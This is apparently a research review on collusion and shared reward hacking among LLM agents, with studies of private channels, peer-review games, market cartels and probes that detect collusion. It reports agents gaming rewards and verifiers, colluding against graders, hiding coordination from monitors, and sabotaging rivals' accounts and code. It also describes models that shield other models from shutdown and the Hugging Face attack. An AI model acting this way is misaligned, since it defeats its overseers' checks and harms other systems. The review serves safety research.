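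Suppose three agents can earn 30 together. Two of them use a private channel to pick suitable jobs and earn 11 each. The third cannot see their messages, duplicates one of their jobs and earns 5, although a free job would have earned it 8. The team earns 27, so its regret is 3. If neither of the two could have earned more than 11, the coalition advantage is also 3, even though they only coordinated sensibly and failed to tell the third agent.

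This ambiguity affects the main result. When two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions received a private channel, their coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. When the researchers instead told the pair to maximise their own combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models. By chance, 15 or more would rise about 1 percent of the time. The evidence that agents follow an instruction to favour their partner is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a private channel alone makes them collude.

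The messages are also ambiguous. In one that the researchers present as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. An AI judge rated the messages as clearly more collusive in 15 of 19 models with the instruction, but in only 2 without it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone could read would help separate the two effects.

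Agents that plotted in their messages often chose actions that were not collusive, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across models, the judge's score correlated only weakly with coalition advantage (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it). An auditor who reads only the messages may therefore accuse agents that did nothing harmful and miss others that gained an unfair advantage without discussing it.

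One reason is that some groups lack the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital experiments, groups achieved their aims reliably only if they included the agent that distributed resources. Colluders can also get in each other's way. When they claimed authority or traded favours to influence the rest of the team, they sometimes all tried to take the same attractive task. In the worst case, their own regret rose to more than two and a half times its usual level.

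### Agents that accept an unfair tool

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose whether to have a private channel, a choice the agents in *Colosseum* did not have. Four agents played either Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or Cleanup, in which players compete for apples but must keep a river clean for more apples to grow. One agent was offered a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players, and either partner could refuse it without penalty.

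One of the tools was a private channel. The other was a secret hint that gave both partners the same advice, for example to let each other's bluffs pass and challenge the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when the offer left out the words about unfairness:

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
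|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

The two models' refusals probably had different causes. Qwen always accepted tools that were openly available to every player, so it distinguished fair from unfair offers. Claude refused the fair tools as well, which suggests it was wary of the offers in general.

Pressure to win only partly explains why models accepted the hint and the private channels. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, but it still accepted every private channel. The eight open-weight models did not change their behaviour.

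An agent that is willing to collude also needs a partner that agrees. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually offered to share the hint with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every invitation, so only 3 and 5 percent of their offers, respectively, led to an alliance. When alliances formed, the partners coordinated against the other players, and lasting score gaps appeared. But Zeng and Rudzicz tested actual play with only four small open-weight models, and the game itself provided the tools for collusion. Agents may be more willing to accept an advantage already available in their environment than to create one in secret.

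### Markets with and without messages

Research on markets suggests that agents can keep prices high whether or not they can communicate directly. Cartels formed in the auction described earlier, where buyers and sellers could message each other, but Ghaemi surveys experiments in which prices stayed high without direct communication.

These results do not show how much the messages added, because the experiments used different markets. The example of the two shops suggests that messages matter most at the start, when each seller would lose money by raising its price first. Once prices are high, sellers can detect undercutting by watching each other's prices, without messages. If so, closing a message channel after a cartel has formed would reduce collusion much less than never opening it.

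### Does closing channels help?

OpenAI closed one channel shortly before the Hugging Face attack, but agents soon built others. Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for each other in the package store since May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found that agents in an evaluation were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. Heavy use by agents crashed the store on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. The first agents of the new evaluation started on the evening of 7 July. Within about 20 hours, some of them were exchanging messages by a different method. Five hours later, an agent unaware of these exchanges set up the main message board.

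The agents may have been unusually quick to do this because their model had been trained while the first board existed. OpenAI reports that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became much more common during one of the model's training runs, and suspects that the subagent training described earlier was the cause. But models from other developers have improvised channels too. Anderson reports that the Mythos 5 agents that coordinated through public code repositories also used accounts that other agents had created.

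Such channels are hard to rule out because anything that one agent can change and another can see may serve as one. Leaving the notes in May required no break-in because OpenAI had given all the agents the same login so that they could install software.

Closing a channel should help most against exploits that require agents to pool their discoveries. In the example with two steps, it would cut the chance of success from 40 percent to 1 percent. It does nothing about a flaw that each agent can find and use alone. It also does little against silent collusion or coordination through a common source of instructions, such as the secret hint. Copies of one model may not even need a hint if the same exploit stands out to all of them.

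There are also reasons to leave a channel open and read it. *Colosseum* reports less collusion when the private channel was audited, and METR could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents had written their plans down. But agents may learn to hide what they write. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding an AI grader to catch it may teach agents to be subtler or to collude against the grader.

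Neither approach removes the reason agents look for each other. The agent that started the main board posted the first message there because it had a task it could not solve and no honest way to finish. OpenAI replaced the package store in July but left the impossible tasks in the evaluation.

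## What reward and system design can prevent

Closing a channel leaves agents with the same motive to exploit their reward. Designers can also change the rewards, choose different verifiers, give agents opposed goals, penalise bad behaviour, or look for signs of collusion inside the models.

### Separate rewards

Suppose two agents each write a program and test the other's. A program written honestly is correct 60 percent of the time, and strict tests pass only correct programs. The agents can instead collude by agreeing on a false answer that both programs return and both sets of tests require. Each agent receives a reward of 3 if its own program passes and 1 if its verdict on the other's program is correct.

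| What the agents do | First agent earns | Second agent earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Both collude | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both return the false answer, but the first tests strictly | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Honest work earns 3 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.8 on average. Collusion earns 3, because the agent's program always passes but its verdict is always wrong. If one agent keeps to the deal, the other can earn 3 + 1 = 4 by returning the false answer and testing strictly.

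If the designers gave both agents the total as a shared reward, collusion would be an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to strict tests would cut the total from 6 to 4. With separate rewards, the same switch raises the agent's own reward from 3 to 4. Strict testing earns an agent more whatever the other does, so if the agents meet only once, collusion fails: both test strictly, and the false answer never passes.

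It can last if they keep meeting, just as the two shops could keep prices high. Suppose both work honestly for good once either breaks the deal, and γ is again the weight on the next round relative to the current one. Colluding is worth 3/(1 − γ), and breaking the deal is worth 4 + 2.8γ/(1 − γ). Collusion lasts if

3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + 2.8γ, which means γ ≥ 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

More generally, if a pass earns a, a correct verdict earns b, and honest code is right with probability q, the threshold is

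γ ≥ b / (a(1 − q)).

Designers can therefore rule out this kind of collusion by raising the reward for correct verdicts. At a reward of 1.2 per correct verdict, honest work earns as much as collusion, and no weight below 1 makes the deal worth keeping. Designers who cannot check every verdict can check one in ten at random and give a reward of 12 for each correct one they check, which gives the same average reward.

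The formula also shows that collusion is easiest to sustain on hard tasks. If honest code is right only 20 percent of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.42. At 90 percent, collusion cannot last because honest work earns 3.7.

Changing partners also helps. Suppose the designers give each agent a new partner, who knows nothing of its past, after one round in five on average. An agent that weights the next round by 0.95 then weights its next round with the same partner by only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is below the threshold of 0.83. But this works only against collusion that depends on what the partner will do later, and accepting unverified work in the peer-review game did not depend on that.

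The calculation also assumes that agents learn what they could gain by breaking the deal. The pricing programs that kept one estimate per price never learned that undercutting had become profitable. Agents that learn in a similar way could go on colluding even where, according to the formula, collusion should stop.

Separate rewards do not fix a flaw that each agent can exploit alone, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had separate scores. Separate rewards also remove an agent's reason to help its teammates. Designers can restore some of that incentive by rewarding agents for their contribution to the group's work, but Anderson expects this to encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. In his example, research agents can see each other's code. If training reinforces the best contributions, the agents may learn to make their work hard to follow so that others cannot take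 credit for it.

### Teams and supervisors in economics

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams whose members choose their own effort, which nobody else can observe, and divide everything the team produces among themselves. He proved that no such division leads all of them to put in the amount of effort that would be best for the team. Suppose two workers split their output equally, and one of them would need at least $6 to be willing to work an extra hour. The hour would add $10 to the output, but the worker would receive only $5 of it and so doesn't work the hour, although the team as a whole would have gained $4.

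Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider, so that the team's pay no longer has to equal its output. The outsider can, for example, pay everyone well if the team reaches a target and keep the money if it does not. This is easier with AI agents, because a reward in training is a number that nobody has to fund. Designers can give every agent the full team score, so each agent has the full incentive to raise it. But in Holmström's model the output is what the employer wants. If the score is misspecified, a shared reward gives every agent the full incentive to exploit the flaw.

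Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models collusion between a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the worker's productivity, and can hide it but not forge it. The worker may gain if the employer never sees the evidence, and can pay the supervisor to hide it. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for reporting the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

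The same principle explains the figure of 1.2 in the example. A lenient verdict raises an agent's chance of receiving a reward of 3 from 60 to 100 percent, so it is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The reward for a correct verdict has to match this amount. Designers could also lower the value of leniency to 1 by reducing the reward for a pass from 3 to 2.5.

Tirole assumed that the worker and the supervisor could make a secret deal that both would keep. AI agents usually have no money to offer, but they can return favours if they meet repeatedly. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, a verifier that writes its own tests can fabricate evidence in favour of bad work. His solution therefore suits systems in which a program can confirm the evidence, as in PROVE, better than those in which the designers have to trust the verifier.

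### Difference rewards

Difference rewards, which pay each agent for what its presence adds to the team's score, can be written as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here G is the team's score, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is z with agent i's actions removed. Agent i cannot affect the second term, so any change it makes to G changes Dᵢ by the same amount. Subtracting that term removes much of the effect of its teammates' work, so an idle agent on a successful team gets no reward.

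Like other methods of credit assignment, difference rewards inherit any flaw in G. Suppose designers score three agents by how many bug reports they close. The first agent fixes three bugs and closes the reports, the second does the same with two, and the third closes five reports without fixing anything. The team's score is 10. Without the third agent it would be 5, so that agent's difference reward is 10 − 5 = 5, the highest in the team, although it contributed nothing to the intended objective. If it instead fixed two bugs and closed only those reports, its reward would fall to 2.

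Difference rewards also fail to remove joint exploits. An agent's actions change its difference reward and the team's score by the same amount, so an exploit that is an equilibrium under the shared reward is still an equilibrium under difference rewards. A rule of this kind reduced the monitor's overrating of bad code in Park's Stanford project, but the formula gives no reason to expect that result in general.

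### Verifiers from different model families

Changing the verifier can help where changing how the reward is divided cannot, because a different model may detect a flaw that the others miss. Anderson argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. He thinks developers usually use a different model but seldom one from a different family.

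Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how similarly copies of one model can behave. In one experiment, agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents that were free to create anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

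Designers can get some variety from a single model by organising its work differently. Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview search for software vulnerabilities together, with a shared forum and peer review. Other copies each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The group found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 21, but the group missed 9 of those 21 despite processing about four times as much text. The two set-ups evidently led the same model to look in different places.

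A varied panel is useful only if its other members act on what one of them finds. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A verifier that spots an exploit may well fail to persuade three others that missed it.

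Designers can catch more cheating by having verifiers judge separately and letting any one of them block the work. If three verifiers each catch 60 percent of cheating, independently of each other, a majority vote catches about 65 percent, while the blocking rule catches 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. The blocking rule also raises more false alarms. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of good work, again independently, the blocking rule rejects about 14 percent of it, compared with less than 1 percent for the majority vote.

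Using a different model does not remove the motive for leniency, however. When Cahyono replaced one agent in the peer-review game with a different model, mutual acceptance usually returned. Verifiers may also have motives that their designers did not intend. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at two Californian universities. The results suggest that an AI manager may judge another agent's work inaccurately if it thinks a poor review could lead to that agent being shut down. Designers could reduce this risk by not telling the verifier what will happen to the agents it reviews.

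### Opposed goals

Opposed rewards give a verifier a reason to find fault. If one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, no deal can benefit both, so even repeated play cannot sustain collusion. The rewards in Wang and colleagues' Code-A1 system come close to this, because the test writer loses reward when it writes trivial tests, and to collude with it the coder would somehow have to make up the loss.

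Ordinary competition is much weaker protection. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit and all had the same costs. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Sellers' goals are only partly opposed, because all of them can gain at customers' expense.

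Opposition between agents can also go too far. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, into a different language. They worked for four hours, at first unaware of each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

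Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never reached a settlement, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But models of the Mythos class often locked out their rivals before making peace, so Anthropic does not conclude that more capable models are simply more peaceful.

The experiment suggests that designers should limit what opposed agents can do to each other, although these agents were not checking each other and their goals conflicted only because their instructions did. A tester needs to run and reject a program, but it does not need permission to edit the program or control the coder's account.

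In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to a performance contest, and the losers dropped their own instructions. The agent working in Rust, one of the three languages, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own version. A truce is a good outcome when agents are fighting over a program, especially if they also ask a human to step in, as some did. But it would be collusion if the agents were a coder and a tester whose conflict is the safeguard.

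### Open channels and penalties

The Google DeepMind researchers who studied the cheating swarm argue against relying on isolation. The Indian Express quotes their warning that taking away agents' legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". The researchers propose attractive channels that people can monitor and audit, penalties that increase with each offence, and rules that the agents help to make.

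Isolating agents can also cause problems. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The DeepMind case supports open channels better than it supports the rest of the proposal. Objectors used the same channels as the cheaters to expose the false proofs, but they could not punish anyone, so we cannot tell from this case whether penalties would have worked. Rules made by the group could also make things worse if most members want to cheat. The agents on the Hugging Face message board made rules about shared files and objections, and used those rules to organise the attack. The principal would at least have to decide which rules the agents may not change.

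Experiments in simulated markets where sellers choose how much to produce suggest that penalties can reduce collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares markets with no rules, markets with written rules only, and markets with an institution that could impose fines, with 90 runs of each. Severe collusion occurred in 50.0 percent of runs with no rules, 44.4 percent with written rules only, and 5.6 percent with fines. The difference between no rules and written rules could easily be chance.

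Fines deter collusion by making it less rewarding than honest work. In the example where two agents test each other's code, collusion earns 0.2 more per round than honesty. If audits catch it in one round out of ten, any fine above 2 removes the advantage. But auditors must be able to recognise collusion, which is easier in a market where the researchers know what competitive behaviour looks like.

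Some systems rely on agents to report each other, and dishonest agents can abuse this. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three competitive settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each setting were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents were models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, and others were models instructed to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report was enough to remove the accused agent immediately.

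The bad agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, though the fine-tuned ones had never been trained or told to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents reported mostly genuine offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this difference to self-interest, since removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else, while in the other settings removing any competitor helps.

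One study found that penalties are harder to abuse if the system keeps a reliability score for each agent and lowers it more steeply with each new false report. The study's best mechanism removed bad agents at the same rate as the simple one, but removed good agents at half the rate. No mechanism was best in every setting.

As a simplified example of such a score, suppose the system removes an agent when the reports against it add up to 1. Each report counts for 1/2 if the agent filing it has a clean record, 1/4 after one false report and 1/16 after two. It would then take sixteen agents with two false reports each to remove a competitor, but two agents with clean records could still do it if both lied. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few bad agents try to recruit others to file reports, so agents can also collude to exploit a penalty system. The system also needs a way to identify false reports.

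### Detecting collusion inside the models

Monitoring a channel reveals only what agents write there. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had committees of language models vote between two options when some members had secret instructions to push the worse one. In 57 percent of these collusion attempts, no colluder publicly argued for that option before the vote. A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of all attempts when set to allow one false alarm per 100 honest cases.

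Researchers have therefore tried to detect collusion from activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate two groups of activations, such as those of colluding and honest agents. Rose and colleagues use one to score each agent and then combine the scores for the whole group. One of their measures, designed for two colluders among four agents, ranks the scores from highest to lowest and computes

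S = ½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄).

If the scores are 2.5, 2.1, 0.3 and 0.1, then S is 2.3 − 0.2 = 2.1, and the large gap suggests the first two agents are working together. Another measure takes the highest score.

Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. In the first, two members of a four-agent committee agree in a private channel to steer the committee's vote on one of 50 cases. Rose and colleagues train the probes on these committees and test them on the other two parts without retraining. One covers different kinds of sabotage and manipulation, such as approving bad code or slanting the news. The other is a blackjack game in which a card counter uses innocent-sounding table talk to tell a partner when to bet more.

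AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the blackjack game, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet, reading only the conversation, caught 11 of 20 collusive games even after seeing examples of collusion from the committees.

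The probes did much worse on the sabotage and manipulation cases. With a limit of 1 percent false alarms, the best method caught only 38 percent of collusive runs. This estimate is rough because this part of the benchmark has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm exceeds the limit. If the estimate holds and one run in 1,000 involves collusion, 100,000 runs would produce 38 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

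Mohsin and Rahman identified a more basic problem with these tests. Every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction, along with a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe built using Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers in the training data, the AUROC rose to 1.00, but it fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing.

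Timing can also make a detector look better than it is. After the vote, a rule that only checks whether anyone chose the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, when a warning would be most useful, this rule had no votes to check, and a probe built by the published method caught only 6 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

Mohsin and Rahman also found signs that activations contain information beyond the instruction. They gave agents the same invitation to collude and let each one decide. A probe trained to separate agents that joined from agents that refused scored 0.98 on new scenarios. The best version caught 45 percent of collusion attempts with a 1 percent false alarm rate, so it is not yet reliable enough to use alone.

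In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, so that it pushed for the worse option without being told to. A probe separated these agents from ones fine-tuned on honest replies almost perfectly (0.995). But at the alarm threshold set on the earlier data, the probe also flagged 21 percent of the honest runs. It may have picked up the style of the colluders' replies rather than a goal.

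The probes have done poorly at detecting unprompted collusion, the kind most relevant to misspecified rewards. Rose and colleagues tried five methods on their own runs of the peer-review game. Three did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. On Shi and colleagues' runs of the same game, Mohsin and Rahman's probe was at chance, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Reading messages can therefore work better than reading activations when agents have no reason to hide. Rose and colleagues found almost no open discussion of collusion in their runs, but they used different agents and examined the reasons agents gave for their verdicts and their later reflections.

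Parallel exploitation is even harder to detect with methods that compare agents within a group. If all four agents exploit the same flaw and score 2.4, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1, the gap S is only 0.2. The highest score would stand out only if the probe had learned to recognise that exploit.

Probes also require access to every model's activations, which companies that rent closed models from other developers do not have. Agents may also learn to evade them. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87 to 71 percent, and to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Lowering the alarm level recovered much of the loss. They did not train agents against the probe, which would be a harder test. If developers rewarded agents for a low probe score, that score would become another proxy for the agents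 to exploit.

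## Why the subject was little studied, and what is still untested

Most experiments on these remedies date from 2026, although the problem is older. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) warned that failures such as reward hacking are more complex and less well understood when several agents interact, and that safety researchers were paying little attention to these multi-agent failures. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues wrote that earlier work had "largely treated reward hacking as a single-agent failure".

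Some researchers had already studied the subject. Foxabbott and colleagues defined collusion formally in 2023, and Wang and colleagues warned of self-collusion in code training six months before Hu and colleagues wrote their paper.

Manheim's list of five failure types leaves out much of the subject. He acknowledged that it excludes cases where agents coordinate to manipulate a system, which are the cases of joint exploitation and collusion. In most of the five types, agents get in each other's way or one agent exploits another. The closest to common exploitation is "accidental steering", in which agents together cause harm without needing to know about each other. Suppose a metric starts at zero and tracks the goal up to 10, but pushing it higher harms the goal. Two agents that each raise it by 4 do no harm, but a third takes it to 12. Similarly, fishing fleets in separate regions can each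 catch the fish they see and together cause the whole population to collapse.

He also thought the failures seen by 2019 had done little damage because the agents were still rudimentary. That may partly explain the delay, since few agents before 2025 could have organised anything like the Hugging Face attack. But the far simpler StarCraft II agents still exploited a team reward by letting enemy shields grow back.

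### Research on cooperative learning

Researchers who train teams of agents usually want them to earn more of a given reward. Manheim noted that most earlier work trained agents together on a single goal, which naturally led them to cooperate. If researchers assume that the reward is correct, they will read a higher score as better teamwork, even when the agents earned it by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

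Developers do notice flaws in team rewards, though, and fix them. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to act as an orchestrator for up to 100 subagents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, the reward was

r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish,

with terms for performance, parallel work and finishing, and weights λ₁ and λ₂ that change in stages during training. The second term invites an obvious exploit, since an orchestrator could start many subagents that contribute nothing. Moonshot therefore also used a measure that separates real parallel progress from padding. Similarly, Wang and colleagues designed CURE's reward so that lenient tests would earn nothing, but their aim was better code.

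Developers who treat an exploit as a bug may fix it without publishing anything. Dharna and colleagues write that stories of such exploits mostly circulate informally, and 16 of the 26 they collected had not been documented before. So the assumption that the reward is correct explains the lack of published studies better than it explains what practitioners knew.

### Research on reward hacking

Researchers who study reward hacking mostly look at one agent at a time. Hu and colleagues list Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) among the studies of individual agents. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* defines reward hacking as "an agent" finding and exploiting flaws in its reward or task. The singular wording is weak evidence by itself, because a definition written for one agent can apply to every agent in a group.

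Better evidence comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review of the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Nearly all the evidence in the review concerns single models. For example, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack its reward in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. On another benchmark, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, and the auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

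The review discusses groups of agents only in connection with the Hugging Face incident. Rogero writes that OpenAI kept training its models while they were hacking an internal system, and that this reinforced "cooperative exploit-seeking". Policy gradient training would have that effect if the agents that communicated earned more reward. However, Rogero cites no comparison of their rewards, so this reading of the incident is plausible but not backed by measurements.

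None of the remedies he reviews is specific to groups. The most successful is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed. A model that then cheats is still following instructions, which seems to keep it from learning other bad behaviour. It's unclear how this would work in a team, where an agent with permission to cheat may pass its code to one without permission.

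Security researchers had studied how bad behaviour spreads between agents, but Hu and colleagues point out that this research deals with malicious instructions, poisoned memories and harmful tools supplied by an outside attacker. Neither field covered copied exploitation, which requires more than one agent but no attacker. The division affected parallel exploitation less, because tests of a single agent already show whether it will find a flaw alone.

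### Research on pricing

Economists had studied collusion between pricing programs for years, but mostly with rewards that were correct from the sellers' point of view, as in Cao and Hu's model.

The methods are also hard to transfer. Cahyono piloted two market games before settling on the peer-review game, but neither gave a usable test. New agents in those markets did not tend to compete, so if prices stayed high after he changed the incentives, he could not tell whether collusion had persisted or the agents were behaving as new agents would. In the peer-review game, new agents begin by rejecting unverified work, which gives a clear baseline.

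But economics also gave him his question. Earlier work had found that pricing programs trained by Q-learning stop colluding when they face a new rival, and he wanted to know whether language models do too. Holmström and Tirole had analysed teams and corruptible supervisors decades earlier. So relevant theory existed well before 2026, but there were few experiments on AI agents.

### Developers' safety reports

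System cards report few tests of groups of AI agents. Besides the basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation Anderson had found in them by 26 August 2026 was Vending-Bench Arena. Its agents compete, so it provides little evidence of how agents with a shared reward would behave.

It did show why such tests are useful, since the results led Anthropic to change the training of a later model. Developers also study groups of agents outside their system cards, as Anthropic did in its experiments on shared machines and markets. Anderson adds that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that some misalignment appears only in certain contexts, although he thinks the report underestimates the danger of many agents failing at once.

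The lack of tests on groups of agents in system cards is probably more a result of the lack of research than a cause of it, because university researchers can run such tests whatever developers choose to report.

### Cost and attribution

Group experiments cost more than tests of a single agent, but several have been cheap enough for small teams. Luo and colleagues trained their model on eight GPUs, Cahyono is the sole author of a study with 1,325 runs, and Park's experiment was a course project.

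Experiments need many runs to produce reliable results. The difference Park found between teams and a single agent was smaller than its standard error. Park would have needed about 30 runs of each version, instead of five, to reduce that error to half the size of the difference.

Working out which agent caused what also takes a lot of work. Rerunning a system with each agent removed in turn takes ten extra runs for ten agents, and removing every pair takes another 45. The 700 or so agents that joined the Hugging Face attack form about 245,000 pairs. In long runs, according to *Colosseum*, auditors have to trace harm back over time as well as across agents. These difficulties explain why researchers know little about large groups, but not why experiments with two or three agents came so late.

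### Training that outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers know little about how the largest developers train groups of agents. Anderson found public information only about subagent training. One survey calls Kimi K2.5 the only industrial case it collected with openly disclosed reinforcement learning of an orchestrator, but the published details are not enough to reproduce the training. For OpenAI's Codex, a coding product that can run several agents in parallel, the survey relies on product material and does not claim that OpenAI has published a training objective.

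Secrecy about training rewards best explains the lack of evidence about frontier models, the most capable ones available, because outsiders cannot look for flaws in a reward they have never seen. It does not explain why there are so few public experiments, since outsiders can write their own flawed reward and train open-weight models on it.

### What has been tested

The table sorts the main evidence by whether the agents' weights changed, how the designers assigned reward, whether the agents ran on the same model, and how and where the exploit arose.

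| Evidence | Weights | Reward | Models | Exploit | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II teams | Updated | Shared | Small game-playing agents | Spontaneous | Simulation |
| Park's coding teams | Updated | Shared in one version | Same | Spontaneous | Laboratory |
| Dash and colleagues | Updated | Set by the model's own verdicts | Same | Spontaneous | Laboratory |
| Luo and colleagues | Updated | Separate, based on evidence | Same | Spontaneous before training | Laboratory |
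| OpenAI training runs from May 2026 | Updated | Unclear | Unclear | Spontaneous | Company's own systems |
| Shi and colleagues | Fixed | Shared | Same | Spontaneous | Laboratory |
| Cahyono | Fixed | Shared | Same and mixed | Spontaneous | Laboratory |
| Hu and colleagues | Fixed in the targets | Separate | Mostly mixed | Trained into the source | Laboratory |
| Vaid | Fixed | Separate | Mostly same | Mostly planted | Laboratory |
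| Zeng and Rudzicz | Fixed | Separate | Same and mixed | Tool supplied | Laboratory |
| Google DeepMind swarm | Fixed | Separate credit | Same | Spontaneous | Laboratory |
| Hugging Face attack | Fixed | Separate | Mixed | Spontaneous | Evaluation that reached outside systems |

Researchers have studied agents with fixed weights fairly well, covering spontaneous and planted exploits, shared and separate rewards, and groups that mix models. There is much less evidence on agents whose weights change during training. Only the cases in the first two rows clearly involve several agents trained together on a flawed shared reward. One is an anecdote about small game-playing agents. In the other, Park's results gave little sign that the exploit needed more than one trained agent.

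No row in the table covers ordinary deployment. For single agents, Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. It rated nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe cases. Rogero cites no such figure for groups of agents.

None of these experiments trained different models together on a shared reward. Wang and colleagues' Code-A1 trained two models together, but gave them opposing rewards to prevent collusion. Luo and colleagues leave open whether their training would work with hundreds of agents, and whether an agent that learns to follow one rule about evidence would also follow a different one.

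### Is the gap closing?

Research on agents that check each other's work has moved quickly. Shi and colleagues published their game in September 2026 and released the records of their runs. By November, Cahyono had used the game to test what keeps mutual acceptance going, and Luo and colleagues had trained a model to resist it. The public records let Luo and colleagues compare their model with ten others without paying to rerun them. Research on copying began with a handful of warnings and now includes controlled experiments, a theorem about when cheating spreads, and a test of that theorem. If work on joint training moves as fast, the gap may close soon.

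So far, almost all of this progress concerns how agents behave after training, or how to train bad behaviour out of them. Hu and colleagues trained each source separately, Vaid trained no models, and Luo and colleagues trained only on their corrected reward. None of the public experiments in the table trained frontier models together on a flawed shared reward.

Results from small models may not predict well what such training would do to larger ones, since Pan and colleagues often saw the harm from a flawed reward appear suddenly as models grew. Rogero, however, reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack their rewards more often. A team of frontier models might find joint exploits that Park's agents could not, or it might recognise such exploits and refuse to use them.

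The OpenAI training runs in which agents left each other notes probably come closest to the missing experiment, but nobody designed them as a test, and they had no comparison group.

As a cheaper first experiment, researchers could train an open-weight model in the peer-review game on the original points, then wipe its memory and let it play again. Untrained agents never accepted each other's work in the first episode. If the trained agents did, the habit would have moved from their memory into their weights.
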